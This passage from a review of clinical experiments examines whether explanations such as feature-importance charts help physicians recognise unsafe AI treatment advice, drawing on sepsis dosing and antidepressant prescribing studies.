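which is 0 if a doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by only 0.01 after safe advice, probably because the unsafe doses were much further from what doctors would normally give.

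Each recommendation appeared on the same screen as four explanations: the difference in Q between the recommended dose and the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important variables, and the three most influential training examples. No physician saw a recommendation without these explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they helped physicians recognise unsafe advice.

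In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) looked for indirect evidence by tracking the eyes of 19 of the physicians. The physicians fixed their gaze on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, mostly because they looked more at the recommendation itself. They fixed their gaze on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. This difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one.

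A more basic reason not to conclude from this that explanations are useless is that each patient's explanations were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. Physicians could not have found the error by reading them, except perhaps by noticing that an explanation did not fit the dose. A real explanation of a bad recommendation might contain a clue, such as an implausible predicted benefit.

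### Explanations that accompany wrong advice

An experiment outside intensive care comes closest to directly testing importance information. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. They simulated the recommendations, made one in three wrong, and paired both correct and wrong ones with every type of explanation.

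Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice. With advice, they scored as follows:

| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A statement that the advice used diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four important features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
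| Prescribing rules relevant to the patient | 0.390 | 0.327 |

If an explanation helps clinicians recognise wrong advice, their score in the last column should stay close to 0.357. The score was lowest with the list of important features, the only type of explanation where wrong advice led to significantly worse choices than no advice. The list also made almost no difference when the advice was correct.

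The scores for wrong advice did not differ significantly between the types of explanation, including no explanation, so we can't conclude that the list made wrong advice more harmful. There is also no sign that knowing the important features protected anyone from a bad recommendation.

### Doctors who improve on poor advice

Doctors can also use advice well without an importance chart. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* with 228 American critical care physicians and six difficult cases, such as a patient with heart failure who had already received a lot of fluid. Each physician treated at least four of the patients, one of them without advice. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

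The advice came from a different kind of system from the AI Clinician. A neural network found 100 similar cases, and the program ranked treatments by the share of those patients who died in hospital. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to one of three formats:

| Format | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
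| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Without advice, physicians made the optimal decision 47.1% of the time. No advice format changed this rate significantly, but physicians did significantly better when given a single recommendation than when told which options to avoid. This surprised the team, which had thought less direct advice would leave more room for independent judgement.

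Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the advice, seemingly in part because they adapted it. When the advice was poor, they more often chose a neighbouring treatment, one that matched the recommendation for one drug and was a step away for the other. When it was good, they chose neighbouring treatments less often than physicians without advice. With poor advice, neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than more distant ones.

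The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so it needs confirmation. Physicians also showed some inappropriate reliance. The single recommendation made them more likely to choose the exact treatment it named, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

The experiment varied the format of the advice but not the explanation. The screen with a single recommendation displayed a statement that the advice was based on the outcomes of 100 similar patients, but no importance chart. The results therefore give no evidence for or against such charts.

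### What clinicians said was missing

Both sepsis studies led by Sivaraman asked clinicians what else they needed. In the newer one, 23 physicians wanted a causal explanation of the advice, and ten wanted to know which clinical features the system used. An importance chart can help identify those features, but it can't provide a causal explanation, because knowing that lactate predicts a recommendation doesn't show why the treatment should help the patient.

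Many of the clinicians who used the AI Clinician wanted information about the patient rather than the program. Eleven of the 24 mentioned further bedside assessment, such as an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help, which they considered more reliable than anything in the system's data. Some objected to the recommendations themselves. One described a dose of 75 mL of fluid over four hours as "like sprinkling water on her", and several would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours without checking its effect.

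Others wanted evidence that using the system improves outcomes, preferably from a randomised trial. Doctors could use such evidence to decide how much to trust the system in general, but they would still have to judge each recommendation.

### Importance charts in particular

None of these experiments tested the kind of chart the two sides argued about in 2019. That chart averages over all patients, so a doctor would see the same bars whether a recommendation was good or bad. The chart could still help indirectly. If lactate had the longest bar and the doctor knew a patient's lactate sample was faulty, the doctor might reasonably distrust the recommendation.

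Lists of variables for individual patients should be more useful than an importance chart, but they did not measurably improve decisions. This is good reason not to assume that importance charts help clinicians judge advice. It doesn't rule out that they can help, because the lists had serious weaknesses. One explained the clustering, another ranked variables by closeness to an average, and the list for antidepressants accompanied simulated advice. A faithful account of why a real system recommended a particular dose might do better.

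A direct test would use real recommendations that experts had already rated as good or bad, and randomly show doctors each one with or without its chart. If A is the share of recommendations that doctors accept, the benefit of the chart is

(A_good − A_bad with the chart) − (A_good − A_bad without it)

In the example with 100 patients, the benefit is 0 for the chart that raised acceptance of all advice from 60% to 80%, and 0.5 for the chart that left total acceptance unchanged. Since many clinicians accept only part of a recommendation, researchers could replace A with the average influence of the advice on the dose.
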